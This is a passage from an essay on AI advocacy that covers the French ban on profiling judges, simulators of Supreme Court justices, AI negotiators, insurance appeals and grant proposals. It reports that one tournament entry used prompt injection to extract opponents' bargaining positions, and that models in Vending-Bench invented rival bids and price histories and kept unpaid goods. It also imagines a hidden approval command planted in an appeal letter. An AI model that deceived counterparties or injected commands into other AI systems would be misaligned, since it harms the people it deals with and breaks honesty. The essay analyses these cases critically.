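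In spring 2017 the French appeal courts of Douai and Rennes tested a predictive software program, and judges and lawyers agreed that it did not meet their needs. The justice ministry gave this account in a 2019 reply to a senator, which appears in a recruitment exam set by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court (*Concours interne de recrutement d'attachés d'administration de l'Etat*, 2020). The software was an early product, and current language models are far more capable.

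A law firm may not need a specialised product to profile a judge. NetDocuments mainly stores and organises law firms' documents, and since 2023 it has added AI tools that answer questions about those documents and draft from them. A firm that has appeared before a judge for years has her orders, some transcripts, and its own winning and losing briefs. A lawyer could ask such a tool what the judge responds to and get a profile of her. The firm's files would be a skewed sample, since they contain only its own clients' cases.

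Either route could probably supply two of the four entries in the warehouse judge's profile. Her opinions would show that she reads statutes by their text, and her standing instructions to lawyers might mention that she likes a short chronology. The other two, her reactions to large demands and to foreign accents, would be much harder to establish, though a language model might still give a confident answer about them.

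### A simulator of Supreme Court justices

In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), mostly at Princeton University, built simulators of the nine US Supreme Court justices and measured how well they worked. The simulators are meant to help lawyers practise for oral argument, in which justices interrupt them with questions. Wealthy clients can pay former judges to hold a rehearsal, called a moot court, while lawyers with less money improvise. Dale Ho, a civil rights lawyer who later became a judge, practised in front of a mirror with questions on shuffled index cards. Zhang and colleagues want AI to narrow this gap.

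They used transcripts of 62 cases argued in the first half of 2024. Each simulator received the facts, the legal question, the conversation so far and the name of the justice who spoke next, and had to write what that justice would say. Some simulators were language models with a prompt, which sometimes described the justice's legal philosophy and political leaning. Others could also search the case files and look up the justice's past votes.

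People who compared pairs of responses often found the simulated ones realistic. The justices' real words won 46 of these comparisons and lost 55. In the rest, people called a tie or rated both responses bad. The best simulator, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, won 72 and lost 31. Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that the model outdid the justices. Real justices sometimes remark on procedure, while the simulators nearly always ask a pointed question, which can look more like what a justice is supposed to do. The people judging also had no experience arguing before an appeal court.

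To see whether the questions would prepare a lawyer for the real hearing, the researchers had each simulator respond to 30 opening statements, three times as each of the nine justices. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60% of the legal issues that came up in the real arguments. The best simulator covered only 41% when an issue counted as covered only if a question addressed every part of it.

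These results are useful to a lawyer preparing for a hearing, but they provide little evidence about whether the simulators captured individual justices. The coverage test pooled the questions of all nine, so a simulator could do well by asking good general questions without tailoring them to each justice. Adding a description of the justice did not noticeably change how hostile or friendly the questions were. Some models' questions did vary by justice. GPT-4o, for example, asked more neutral questions as Chief Justice John Roberts than as Justice Samuel Alito, which fits earlier research on the two men.

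The simulators were also too agreeable. The researchers inserted remarks by lawyers that a real justice would be expected to challenge. When a lawyer was rude to the court, even the best simulators objected less than 40% of the time. When a lawyer switched sides and argued for the opponent, they objected less than 10% of the time. The simulators also asked a narrower range of questions than the real justices and often missed misleading uses of numbers.

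An advocate trained against such a simulator could learn that almost anything is acceptable. It might not learn what sways Roberts or Alito, because the simulators predict questions and nobody tested whether they reproduce the justices' biases. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may imitate a judge better. That improvement would help an underfunded lawyer rehearse, but it would also help an advocate search for a judge's weaknesses.

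### The website that alarmed French judges

In 2016 two French developers, Michaël Benesty and Anthony Sypniewski, created SupraLegem, a free website that used machine learning to sort the decisions of administrative courts. Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019), by the legal scholars Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen, recounts that Benesty also published an analysis of asylum decisions showing that some judges rejected almost every applicant while others rejected few. Langford and Madsen considered this compelling evidence of bias because the sample was large and the courts had assigned the cases at random.

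One of the site's creators, writing as pommedeterresautee in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, describes the project more modestly, as a side tool for finding tax decisions that was never meant to score judges. But visitors could use it to compare judges, and judges' unions raised concerns with a government commission on publishing court decisions, chaired by the law professor Loïc Cadiet. According to pommedeterresautee, a union of administrative judges complained that the site labelled judges as for or against foreigners, and feared a surge in requests for judges to step aside. The Union syndicale des magistrats, which represents judges and prosecutors in the ordinary courts, feared that comparisons would put pressure on judges' impartiality through the media, their managers and their career prospects.

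But another judges' union, the Syndicat de la magistrature, opposed removing names from published decisions on the principle that judges should not hide.

Senior judges raised two further objections, both reprinted by the Conseil d'État. Jean-Marc Sauvé, then its vice-president, feared in 2018 that judges under statistical surveillance would follow the majority of their colleagues because it felt safer. Jacques-Henri Stahl, another of its judges, doubted that the statistics meant much. French judges often decide in panels and keep their deliberations secret, so a name on a decision may reveal little about which judges supported it. The president of a chamber also signs its orders rejecting inadmissible claims, so a program that counted signatures would make the president look harsher than the other judges.

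Stahl's example is a serious problem for any ranking of named judges, including asylum judges, unless the analyst separates those orders from other decisions. Sauvé's worry is more debatable. If two judges receive similar cases at random and one refuses 95% of applicants while the other refuses 20%, moving both towards the average would at least treat applicants more equally. But the average could be wrong, and a judge who was right to differ from her colleagues would feel the same pressure as a prejudiced one.

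### What Article 33 prohibits

Parliament was then deciding how to put nearly all court decisions online. The Senate wanted to prevent any risk that readers could identify the judges. A committee of the National Assembly, the lower house, objected that this would mean deleting whole passages and defeat the purpose of publication. The Assembly instead proposed leaving judges' names in and restricting what people could do with them.

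The ban came from *Amendement n° 1425* of November 2018 (Terlier, Forteza and colleagues, 2018). It became part of Article 33 of the justice reform law of 23 March 2019, which put the same wording into the codes for administrative and ordinary courts. In the version reproduced by the Conseil d'État, nobody may reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks with the purpose or effect of "evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their actual or supposed professional practices". The French word for judges here, *magistrats*, also covers prosecutors.

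The text isn't limited to companies, software or publication, and it has no exception for research or journalism. Because it includes the word "effect", it may also cover someone who had another purpose. But it applies only to identity data, so anyone may still analyse decisions without using the judges' names. Predictice's *Code de l'organisation judiciaire*, a French legal AI company's online edition of the code, advertises analysis of 900 types of claim alongside the code's text. A French lawyer can therefore find out what courts usually award for a crushed hand, as long as the analysis doesn't single out a judge.

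The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a €300,000 fine, taken from the offence of collecting personal data unfairly. Under general French criminal law, a company can face up to five times that fine. Data protection sanctions can also apply.

Terlier and colleagues gave two examples of claims they wanted to prevent: that one judge is harsher than another, and that a judge rules more often for women than for men. If the second claim were true and the cases were comparable, it would be evidence of prejudice, and litigants would have good reason to want to know.

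### The Constitutional Council's reasons

Members of the National Assembly challenged the ban before the Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), which reviews French laws before they take effect. They argued that knowing more about how judges decide would make litigants more equal, and that the ban therefore violated equality before the law and the right to a fair trial.

The Conseil constitutionnel rejected this on 21 March 2019. It reasoned that Parliament wanted to stop people from using personal data to profile judges, because profiles could lead people to pressure judges or choose courts strategically, which could distort the working of the justice system. It therefore concluded that the ban drew no unjustified distinction between litigants and did not upset the balance between the parties.

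That brief reasoning barely answers the challengers' argument about equality. A large firm that appears in a court every week learns its judges' habits without any database. Published statistics could reduce its advantage over a person with one case in a lifetime. The Council also did not discuss freedom of expression in connection with profiling, although it said generally that the prohibition violated no other constitutional requirement. It upheld the sentence containing the prohibition but did not mention the next sentence, which sets the penalties.

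The Council also did not mention tailoring to the judge. An advocate who opens with a figure of $900,000 because of a judge's profile is neither pressuring the judge, in the Council's sense, nor choosing the court. The ban still covers the profile, but for reasons that have little to do with persuasion.

### Objections and replies

Writing in Verfassungsblog, Langford and Madsen accept that protecting the authority of the courts can be a legitimate aim. In *Prager and Oberschlick v. Austria* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights allowed states to protect judges from destructive attacks that are essentially unfounded. Langford and Madsen's main objection is that the French law goes much further than this aim requires. It treats a careful statistical study like a campaign of abuse, and it could even apply to ordinary legal scholarship that traces a doctrine to a particular judge. They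 also think open scrutiny strengthens the courts' authority in the long run.

A defender of the ban could reply that American judges sign their opinions and publish their dissents, while French courts issue judgments as institutions. If a judge's name on a French judgment reveals little, ranking judges by name may mislead the public and harm the judges. This is a good reason to be careful with such rankings, and perhaps to punish reckless ones, but it is a weaker reason to ban sound research as well, especially on judges who sit alone.

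The ban may also hinder a litigant who suspects prejudice. In the variant of the warehouse case where the worker has the accent, his lawyer could ask the judge to step aside because of how she has treated other witnesses with accents. In France, a lawyer who collected her published decisions to support such a request would be analysing her professional practices. A court might well decide that the right to an impartial judge comes first, but a cautious lawyer would not want to risk up to five years in prison to find out, however rarely prosecutors bring charges.

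### Proposals to hide the names altogether

Since 2019 the French debate has moved from the analysis of judges' names to their publication. In May 2025 the Union syndicale des magistrats (2025) demanded that published decisions omit the names of all judges and clerks. It cited organised crime and violent attacks on court staff, made worse by social media, and said that Luxembourg already hides the names.

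In *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (Ludet, 2025), a working group appointed by the justice minister proposed, almost unanimously, removing the names of judges, clerks and lawyers from the free public database. The ban on profiling would stay word for word. Legal publishers, technology companies and others who need fuller versions could obtain them under paid agreements with the Cour de cassation, the highest ordinary court. A separate proposal by Green and left-wing members, published by the Assemblée nationale, would extend the profiling ban to lawyers' names to prevent biased rankings and algorithmic analysis of their strategies. In November 2025, slides from the Council of Europe (2025) still listed removing judges' names as under consideration.

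In June 2026 the National Assembly considered a criminal justice bill with an article that would have hidden the names, and adopted amendments deleting that article. Houlié (2026), in *Amendement n° 6*, argued that removing the names would make decisions harder to understand and analyse. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n° 26*, added that private companies with enough money could build their own databases or reconstruct the missing information, while citizens and independent researchers could not.

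That last argument matters for AI advocates. Hiding judges' names from the public would make it harder for a newspaper to notice that a judge discounts accented witnesses, but it would be much less of an obstacle to a large insurer that has kept every judgment it received.

### Limits outside France

In 2019, Langford and Madsen described France as the first country to explicitly ban research on individual judges. Luxembourg instead withholds judges' names, according to the Union syndicale des magistrats. During the French debate, Forteza and Belhamiti wrote in *Amendement n° CL721* (2018) that no European country then did so.

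European data protection law also restricts these profiles, though less directly. A judge's rulings are personal data when linked to her name, so a company needs a legal basis for analysing them, and she may have a right to object. The company would find it even harder to justify recording her political opinions or religion. But the law requires member states to exempt journalism and academic work where needed to protect free expression, while the text of the French ban contains no such exemptions.

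The United States is far more permissive. TRAC, a research organisation founded at Syracuse University, publishes the asylum denial rates of named immigration judges. A ban like the French one would probably violate the First Amendment. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that barred drug companies from using doctors' prescribing records for marketing without the doctors' consent. Salespeople had used the records to tailor their pitches to each doctor, much as an advocate might use a judge's past rulings. Judges are public officials and their rulings are public records, so the case for a restriction would be weaker than it was for doctors.

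A narrower American law protects federal judges' safety. The Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act of 2022 is named after a federal judge's son whom a disgruntled lawyer murdered at the family's home. It lets federal judges have their home addresses and similar details removed from the internet, but it does not restrict analysis of their rulings.

### Choosing the judge

A litigant can also use a profile to pick the judge, which lawyers call judge shopping. American courts sometimes punish this but allow the analysis behind it. In 1999 a federal appeals court upheld sanctions against Geoffrey Fieger, a Michigan lawyer who had filed several nearly identical complaints and dropped those that did not go to the judge he wanted.

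A more recent dispute began in Alabama in 2022, when two groups of lawyers challenged a state ban on certain medical treatments for transgender minors. After both cases went to Judge Liles Burke, the lawyers withdrew them, and some soon filed a new case with different plaintiffs. A panel of three federal judges found in 2023 that 11 lawyers had tried to get around the random assignment of cases, and Burke sanctioned three of them in 2025. The lawyers correctly argued that federal rules let plaintiffs withdraw a case that early, but the judges thought they had used the rule in bad faith.

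Other ways of choosing a judge are legal. In some federal courthouses a single judge hears nearly all the cases, so anyone entitled to file there knows who will decide. By 2021 roughly a quarter of American patent lawsuits were going to one judge, Alan Albright in Waco, Texas. In 2022 his district began spreading new patent cases filed in Waco among a dozen judges. In 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, recommended random assignment across a whole district for cases that seek to block a law or policy statewide or nationally. The recommendation isn't binding, and the Northern District of Texas declined to follow it.

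Random assignment removes the benefit of knowing before filing which judge is most favourable, but an advocate can still tailor its argument once the court has named the judge. Judge shopping leaves evidence, such as a withdrawn case and a new one filed days later, but when an advocate rewrites its opening for a particular judge, the other side sees only the final version.

### What a ban can reach

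A ban on profiling judges works best against a product that displays their names. The table applies the wording of the French law to several uses of published decisions. The entries are interpretations, not court rulings.

| Use of the decisions | Under the French ban | Could an outsider detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| A website ranks named judges by how often they refuse asylum | Prohibited | Easily |
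| A company reports average awards by type of injury | Permitted | Easily |
| A researcher compares judges but replaces their names with codes | Probably prohibited, since sorting the decisions requires the names | Yes, on publication |
| A lawyer gives an AI model one judge's decisions and asks how she reasons | Probably prohibited | Rarely |
| An AI advocate learns from its results which arguments win in a particular chamber | Unclear | Hardly ever |

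The lawyer in the fourth row doesn't need a judge-analytics product. A language model can read 30 of a judge's past judgments in its context (the text it is given for one task) and infer that the judge prefers textual arguments. It keeps no profile afterwards unless someone saves the answer. Even if the lawyer doesn't ask for an analysis of the judge, an instruction to "make this brief as persuasive as possible", with the judgments attached, could have the same result.

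Removing the judge's name from the 30 judgments would change little if the lawyer had already used it to select them. In a small court, a court number and a date may be enough to identify a judge, and some judges have a recognisable style.

The advocate in the last row might not use names. Its developer could train it on thousands of past claims, each labelled with the court, chamber and result. If one judge hears most of a chamber's cases, the advocate can learn to tailor its arguments to her without any record of who she is. A prosecutor would have to argue that a chamber number counts as identity data and that the developer is responsible for what the system inferred from it. Even an inspector with full access to the model might find nothing resembling a profile of her.

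The ban might not cover data from outside the public database either. The Conseil constitutionnel described it as covering names in decisions that the courts make available to the public electronically, so a court might treat a firm's own case files, or its lawyers' notes from hearings, as outside the ban. Lawyers have always remembered how judges behave, and no legislature could sensibly forbid that.

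The ban is therefore most effective against people who work openly, including the journalists and researchers most likely to expose a judge's prejudice. They have to publish what they find for anyone to correct it, while an AI advocate can exploit the prejudice without telling anyone.

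## AI in negotiations, claim appeals and grant applications

The French ban protects judges, prosecutors and court clerks, but much advocacy is addressed to other people, as when a shop haggles with a wholesaler, a patient contests an insurer's refusal to pay, or a scientist applies for research money. In these settings an advocate seldom knows much about the person deciding, and fewer rules limit what it may write.

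| Setting | Who decides | What the advocate may usually keep back | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | The other side, in its own interest | How far its principal would go | The other side |
| Claim appeal | The insurer's reviewer, then often an independent one | Legal arguments that help the insurer | Reviewers with access to the medical records |
| Grant application | Scientists who score proposals, and officials who act on the scores | Doubts that the form doesn't ask about | Reviewers, and the funder after the award |

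### Bluffing, lying and anchoring

Suppose an AI advocate is buying bottled water for a shop. The shop would pay up to $1.20 a bottle, and the wholesaler would accept anything above 50 cents. The advocate could say the shop won't go above 80 cents, which is a bluff. It could say another wholesaler has offered 60 cents when none has, which is a lie. Or it could open with an offer of 20 cents to anchor the negotiation, which exploits a bias.

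The bluff is untrue too, but the Model Rules generally allow it, and the 20-cent offer contains no false statement at all.

The wholesaler decides for itself, unlike a judge, whose mistakes cost someone else money. It can walk away, name its own figure, ask to see the rival quote, or bluff in return. There is also no correct price for an anchor to distort, since any price between 50 cents and $1.20 leaves both sides better off than no deal. They are bargaining over how to divide the 70-cent difference.

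The wholesaler therefore can't reasonably expect the shop to reveal its limit or open with a neutral offer, but it can expect the truth about facts it can't check. A seller can guard against a low opening offer by working out its own price beforehand, but it can't guard against an invented quote, however careful it is.

This reasoning is weaker when the two sides are unequal. A tenant who must find a home by Friday can't easily walk away from a landlord's AI advocate that has bargained with thousands of tenants. Some negotiations also have something closer to a correct answer. If the warehouse worker's employer settles out of court, the medical notes still support about $200,000, and an anchor can move the payment away from that amount.

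### A tournament of AI negotiators

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which a team led by MIT researchers recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for AI negotiators. Every negotiator ran on the same small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in results came from the instructions. In about 120,000 negotiations, the negotiators bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, reports more than 180,000 negotiations for the published version.

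Another model rated each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm negotiators reached deals more often but got less from the deals they made. Dominant negotiators got more from their deals but created less value for the two sides together. Neither quality amounts to exploiting a bias, since a friendly tone may be ordinary courtesy and a firm one may reflect a strong position.

One entry exploited a weakness in its opponents through prompt injection, placing text in a message that the other AI system treats as a command. This made them reveal their bargaining positions. When an opponent then offered worse terms than it had revealed, the entry asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" It claimed more value than any other entry but ranked in the bottom 4% on opponents' ratings of the experience. Its creator reported working for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

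The organisers also counted the opponents' ratings and the total value created, so a different entry won overall. The winner worked out its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before making an offer. It reached a deal 81% of the time and still ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed. A developer who rewarded only the value claimed would have picked the entry that used prompt injection.

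Walsh points out that people would probably recognise such a request for private information as inappropriate, so this trick doesn't carry over to them. Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people bargain with the AI negotiators. These people's ratings of the experience correlated moderately with those of AI counterparts (r = 0.54), which suggests that warmth raises both, but the correlation doesn't show which tactics get money out of people.

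### People bargaining with AI

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had people divide 100 points with either another participant or a GPT-based agent. The first player made an offer. If the second player refused it, they made a counteroffer, and if the first player refused that, the first player made a final offer. Each new round multiplied the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4. If the final offer was refused, both got nothing.

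Two players who cared only about points could work backwards from the end:

- At the last stage, the first player could demand all 100 points, worth 100 × 0.6² = 36 after two delays.
- At the middle stage, the second player would have to offer 60, since 60 × 0.6 = 36. The remaining 40 would be worth 40 × 0.4 = 16.
- At the start, the first player could therefore offer 16 and keep 84.

Real players depart from this solution, partly because they care about fairness. Fu and colleagues found that players cared less about fairness when facing a machine, and offered more to human opponents than to the AI agent. In a third version, where the agent's earnings could go to another participant, people were more willing to accept unfair offers from it but didn't offer it significantly more.

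The third version is closest to advocacy, because an AI advocate always bargains for somebody. Truthfully mentioning the principal may therefore get better terms. That seems acceptable, since it is fair to care about who gains from a deal, but inventing a principal with sick children would be lying.

Fu and colleagues also review experiments that bear more directly on anchoring. Shen and Jin (2024) found that consumers adjusted their counteroffers less when an algorithm made the offer, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. If this holds more widely, an AI advocate's opening figure may influence people more than a person's would, even when the advocate chose the figure only for that effect. Chen and Huang (2026) had people acting as retailers bargain with AI suppliers. The results mostly resembled those between people, but the AI suppliers won higher prices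 when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. That may reflect better calculation rather than exploitation.

Evidence on how people react to an AI negotiator's manner is also mixed, according to Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*. They propose setting an agent's warmth and dominance on numerical scales and searching for the settings with the best results, which could include the other side's satisfaction. They also cite research in which human negotiators who shifted from positive to negative emotion won larger concessions than those who were negative throughout. A person would struggle to make this shift on cue, but an AI advocate could express anger at the same point in every negotiation. The AI would be exploiting a bias if nothing in the deal justified the anger.

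Losing to a better AI negotiator may be hard to notice. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In two of the four markets, each employee had an even chance of being represented by a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Yet people rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference. Both sides were represented by AI, and nothing suggests that the stronger model got better prices by exploiting biases. But the result weakens the assumption that the other side in a negotiation can protect its own interests, at least when it has delegated the bargaining.

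### Lies to simulated suppliers

The clearest misconduct by AI negotiators has been lying. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compares people and small OpenAI models bargaining over a price. People invented an alternative offer 3% of the time, compared with 7% for the worst model. Anchoring followed by gradual concessions was a separate and far more common strategy. It was the main one for GPT-4.1-nano, at 50%, compared with 18% for people.

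More capable models have lied in Vending-Bench, a business simulation run by the company Andon Labs. A model starts with $500 and a vending machine and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. Its score is its bank balance at the end, according to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in July 2026, a record at the time, while inventing competing bids in its dealings with suppliers.

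An invented bid is a lie about a fact, the second of the shop's three moves. It works because the supplier believes it, and even a supplier with perfect judgment could. The test therefore shows that a model will deceive a counterparty for money, but not that it looks for cognitive biases.

Three later models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, also deceived suppliers, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. A false price history combines two of the shop's moves, lying and giving the supplier a low figure to start from.

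Vending-Bench results don't show whether deception raises earnings, because the models tested differ in many other ways and no one has published a comparison of the same model with and without deception. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that this earlier model still took part in price cartels but showed none of its predecessors' deceptive behaviour, and that it earned less. But Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers and averaged $9,235, well below Opus 5.

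The suppliers were also simulated, and some were out to cheat the model, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. A model might lie less to an honest person. Nobody stopped the model either. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the July test, in which rival models could email reports to a simulated management. The management always replied that it had received the report and might or might not act, but it never intervened. A real wholesaler could ask to see the competing quote, and in many countries could sue over a lie that cost it money.

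None of these tests measured whether a model chose its opening figure to influence a person, but a model could learn to do this by practicing against other models. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports 100 simulated price negotiations in which recent models bargained against copies of themselves, and first offers still strongly influenced the final prices. Training against such models would therefore reward the kind of extreme opening offer that also works on people.

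### Appeals against insurers

American health insurers on the public marketplaces denied 19% of in-network claims in 2024, or about 85 million, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*. Very few patients appeal. Several companies now offer AI systems that write the appeal for them.

One of them, Claimable, charges about $50 for a letter with medical and legal arguments. Its co-founder put the success rate at 75%, according to WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials*. Counterforce Health, which is free, reports 70% to 75%. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, advises treating such figures as marketing claims.

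Whether the success rates of AI-assisted appeals are impressive depends on the comparison. When Claimable launched, HIT Consultant (2024) reported that 80% of appeals in its pilot succeeded, 1.6 times the usual rate, which implies that about half of appeals normally succeed. But in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that serve many older Americans, patients and doctors who appealed a refusal to approve treatment in advance won 80.7% of the time in 2024. Rates also vary by treatment. Healthcare Dive reported that in a study of about 51,000 New York cases, more than 78% of appeals over home healthcare succeeded, compared with just over half of those over prescription drugs.

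Claimable's customers differ from all of these groups. Many have chronic illnesses, they cared enough to pay for a letter, and the company can decide which kinds of claim to take on. A fair test would randomly give some patients with denied claims an AI-written letter and others the usual help. Until someone runs one, the published rates don't show that AI letters win more often than letters by people. (DoNotPay had the same problem when its founder said in 2016 that it had won 160,000 of 250,000 disputes over parking tickets.)

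The larger benefit may come from getting people to appeal at all. In 2024, Medicare Advantage plans denied 4.1 million requests for advance approval, and patients or doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, or about 470,000. If AI raised the success rate of those appeals from 80.7% to 85%, about 20,000 more patients would get their treatment approved. If AI instead doubled the number of appeals, and only half of the additional ones succeeded, about 235,000 more would. Getting more people to appeal requires clear letters and less paperwork, but not exploiting anyone's biases.

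These products tailor letters to the patient's records, the insurer's policy and the medical literature. Public descriptions don't suggest that they also tailor them to an individual reviewer. A patient rarely knows who will read the appeal, so there is usually nobody to profile. Counterforce's system also draws on past successful appeals, so it could in principle learn what sways a particular insurer's staff as well as which evidence they need. But the public record shows only that people use AI to write appeals, not that the letters exploit biases.

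Fabrication is a more immediate risk. POZ quotes Carmel Shachar of Harvard Law School as saying that laypeople can find it hard to tell good AI work from hallucination. A letter that cites a nonexistent study may impress the patient who signs it. A reviewer with the medical records can catch an invented symptom, but checking an unfamiliar study takes longer.

### When the insurer's AI decides first

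Insurers use automation too. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a computer program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. According to Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, Michelle Mello and her colleagues point out that older algorithms and human reviewers make frequent errors, and that confusing letters discourage patients from appealing.

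High success rates on appeal show that reviewers overturn many first decisions. They don't prove that most denials are wrong, because patients with good cases are presumably more likely to appeal. If a program made the first decision, the appeal may be the first time a person seriously considers the case.

Unlike a wholesaler, an insurer's reviewer has to apply the terms of a policy, so there is a right answer, as there is in court. But the reviewer also works for the company that would pay the claim. Federal law therefore lets most patients take a medical dispute to an independent reviewer afterwards.

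When an insurer lets a program refuse a claim, the patient can answer the denial directly by showing which policy requirement the program misapplied. This will often be enough if the patient has a good case. The patient might understandably feel entitled to use any trick against the insurer, and the denial may itself anchor the reviewer. But the reviewer may have had no part in the first decision, and if the case is weak, exploiting a bias would make the insurer pay for something the policy doesn't cover. Other customers would eventually share the cost.

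Insurers could also use AI to read the appeals. A letter could then contain a hidden command to approve the claim, much like the prompt injection in the MIT competition. That would exploit a flaw in the AI, and a person who checked only the AI's summary might never see the command.

### Limits on AI-written grant proposals

Grant applicants compete against people whose proposals they never see. If an AI advocate sways a panel with a famous name or a confident tone, the scientist who loses the funding cannot reply and probably never learns why, which leaves reviewers and funders as the only check.

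The US National Institutes of Health, the country's main funder of medical research, has responded mostly to the volume of applications. NIH (2025) limited each lead researcher to six applications per calendar year, with exceptions for training and conference grants, after finding that AI tools had let some submit more than 40 in one round. It also won't consider proposals "substantially developed by AI" to be the applicant's original ideas. If NIH detects AI use after an award, it may refer the case for a misconduct investigation, withhold money or end the grant.

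The limit on applications probably prevents more exploitation than the rule on authorship does. Reviewers often disagree about the same proposal, so success depends partly on chance. If every application had an independent 10% chance, a researcher who sent 40 would win at least one grant with probability 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 99%. With six, the probability would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. One person's applications aren't independent, so the true gap is smaller. But someone who can submit 40 versions can also learn by trial and error what reviewers like.

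The authorship rule doesn't address persuasion. It lets a researcher who writes every word alone exploit reviewers' respect for prestige, but it might bar a researcher with weak English from using AI to draft an honest section. The rule is also hard to enforce, because nobody has defined precisely when AI has "substantially" developed a proposal.

### How AI-assisted proposals fare

Most data on AI in grant applications can't show whether it helps applicants win funding. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) analysed 221,425 abstracts of projects funded by two American agencies and one British one, looking for words and phrases that language models overuse. Because the data include only funded projects, they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

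Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, had rarer material, namely all the proposals that two large American universities had submitted to NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), including those that failed. To estimate how much AI had contributed to each abstract, they used a method that treats its wording as a mixture:

frequency of a word = (1 − α) × its frequency in human text + α × its frequency in AI text

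α is the estimated share of sentences that AI wrote or altered. The human frequencies came from abstracts of grants that began in 2021, before AI writing tools were common, and the AI frequencies came from versions of the same abstracts that GPT-3.5 rewrote. α rose sharply after 2022. The abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and the other with an α of about 10% to 15%.

Qian and colleagues then compared proposals by the same researcher, which controls for fixed differences between researchers in talent or reputation. At NIH, a proposal at the 75th percentile of AI use had about a 4-percentage-point higher chance of funding than one at the 25th. At NSF, they found no significant difference. These results are correlations, and the same researcher might use AI more on proposals that also got more time or had better preliminary results.

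If AI did raise the chance of funding at NIH, one possible reason is that the science was better. NIH grants with more AI use led to about 5% more papers, but not to significantly more highly cited ones. This is at most weak evidence of better science, because researchers who use AI for proposals probably also use it to write papers faster, and the data cover only the first year or two of each grant.

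Clearer prose is another possible reason. Language models are good at making confusing abstracts clearer, and a reviewer who understands a project better has a legitimate reason to score it higher. But Qian and colleagues didn't measure clarity, and NSF reviewers presumably like clear writing too.

The third is that AI moves proposals towards reviewers' tastes. Proposals with more AI use were closer in content to what the same agency had funded the year before. The similarity was probably not just in wording, since having AI rewrite the 2021 abstracts barely changed how distinctive they were. If reviewers favour familiar ideas, such proposals would have an advantage largely unrelated to merit. However, NSF proposals also moved closer to recently funded work and gained no detectable advantage. Familiarity alone therefore can't explain the NIH result, unless NIH reviewers value it more than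 NSF reviewers do.

Even if familiarity helps, it would be hard to call this exploiting a bias. An agency's past awards partly reflect its priorities, and a scientist who studies them is much like a lawyer who learns that a judge reads statutes by their text. The harm is mainly to science as a whole, which may end up with fewer unusual projects. Qian and colleagues have no evidence that anyone asked AI to find reviewers' weaknesses, or that it did so unasked.

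An experiment could separate some of these explanations. A funder could give reviewers three versions of the same proposal, with one in the researcher's own words, one that AI had edited for clarity, and one that AI had rewritten to resemble recent winners without changing the methods or evidence. If the edited version scored higher than the original, clarity would be the likely reason. If the third version scored higher still, the reviewers would be rewarding resemblance to recent winners rather than the science.

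## Writing a rule for acceptable AI advocacy

The developer of an AI advocate has to decide in advance how it may influence a grant panel, a judge or a wholesaler. AI companies publish rules for their general-purpose models, and the European Union has banned some manipulative AI. Neither directly covers a system that argues to one person on behalf of another, so a developer would have to work out what the existing rules imply for the warehouse case and then add more specific ones.

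### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and character the company wants its Claude models to have. It says Claude should not influence people through techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses", and should appeal to emotions only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. If these standards cover Claude's influence on a judge who reads its work, they rule out both the $900,000 demand and the questions about the supervisor's accent.

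It is less clear that they apply to her. The constitution's honesty standards cover what Claude sincerely asserts, so a one-sided brief written at a user's request is not a lie. They also concern Claude's own conduct, so when a user wants help influencing somebody else, the guidance on avoiding harm applies instead, and it calls for weighing harms and benefits. A brief that Claude drafts and a lawyer signs could fall under either the honesty standards or the harm guidance. If Claude is influencing the judge, it should not suggest the demand. If the lawyer is, Claude has to weigh an extra $100,000 for an injured man against the same loss to his employer, and it might well decide to help.

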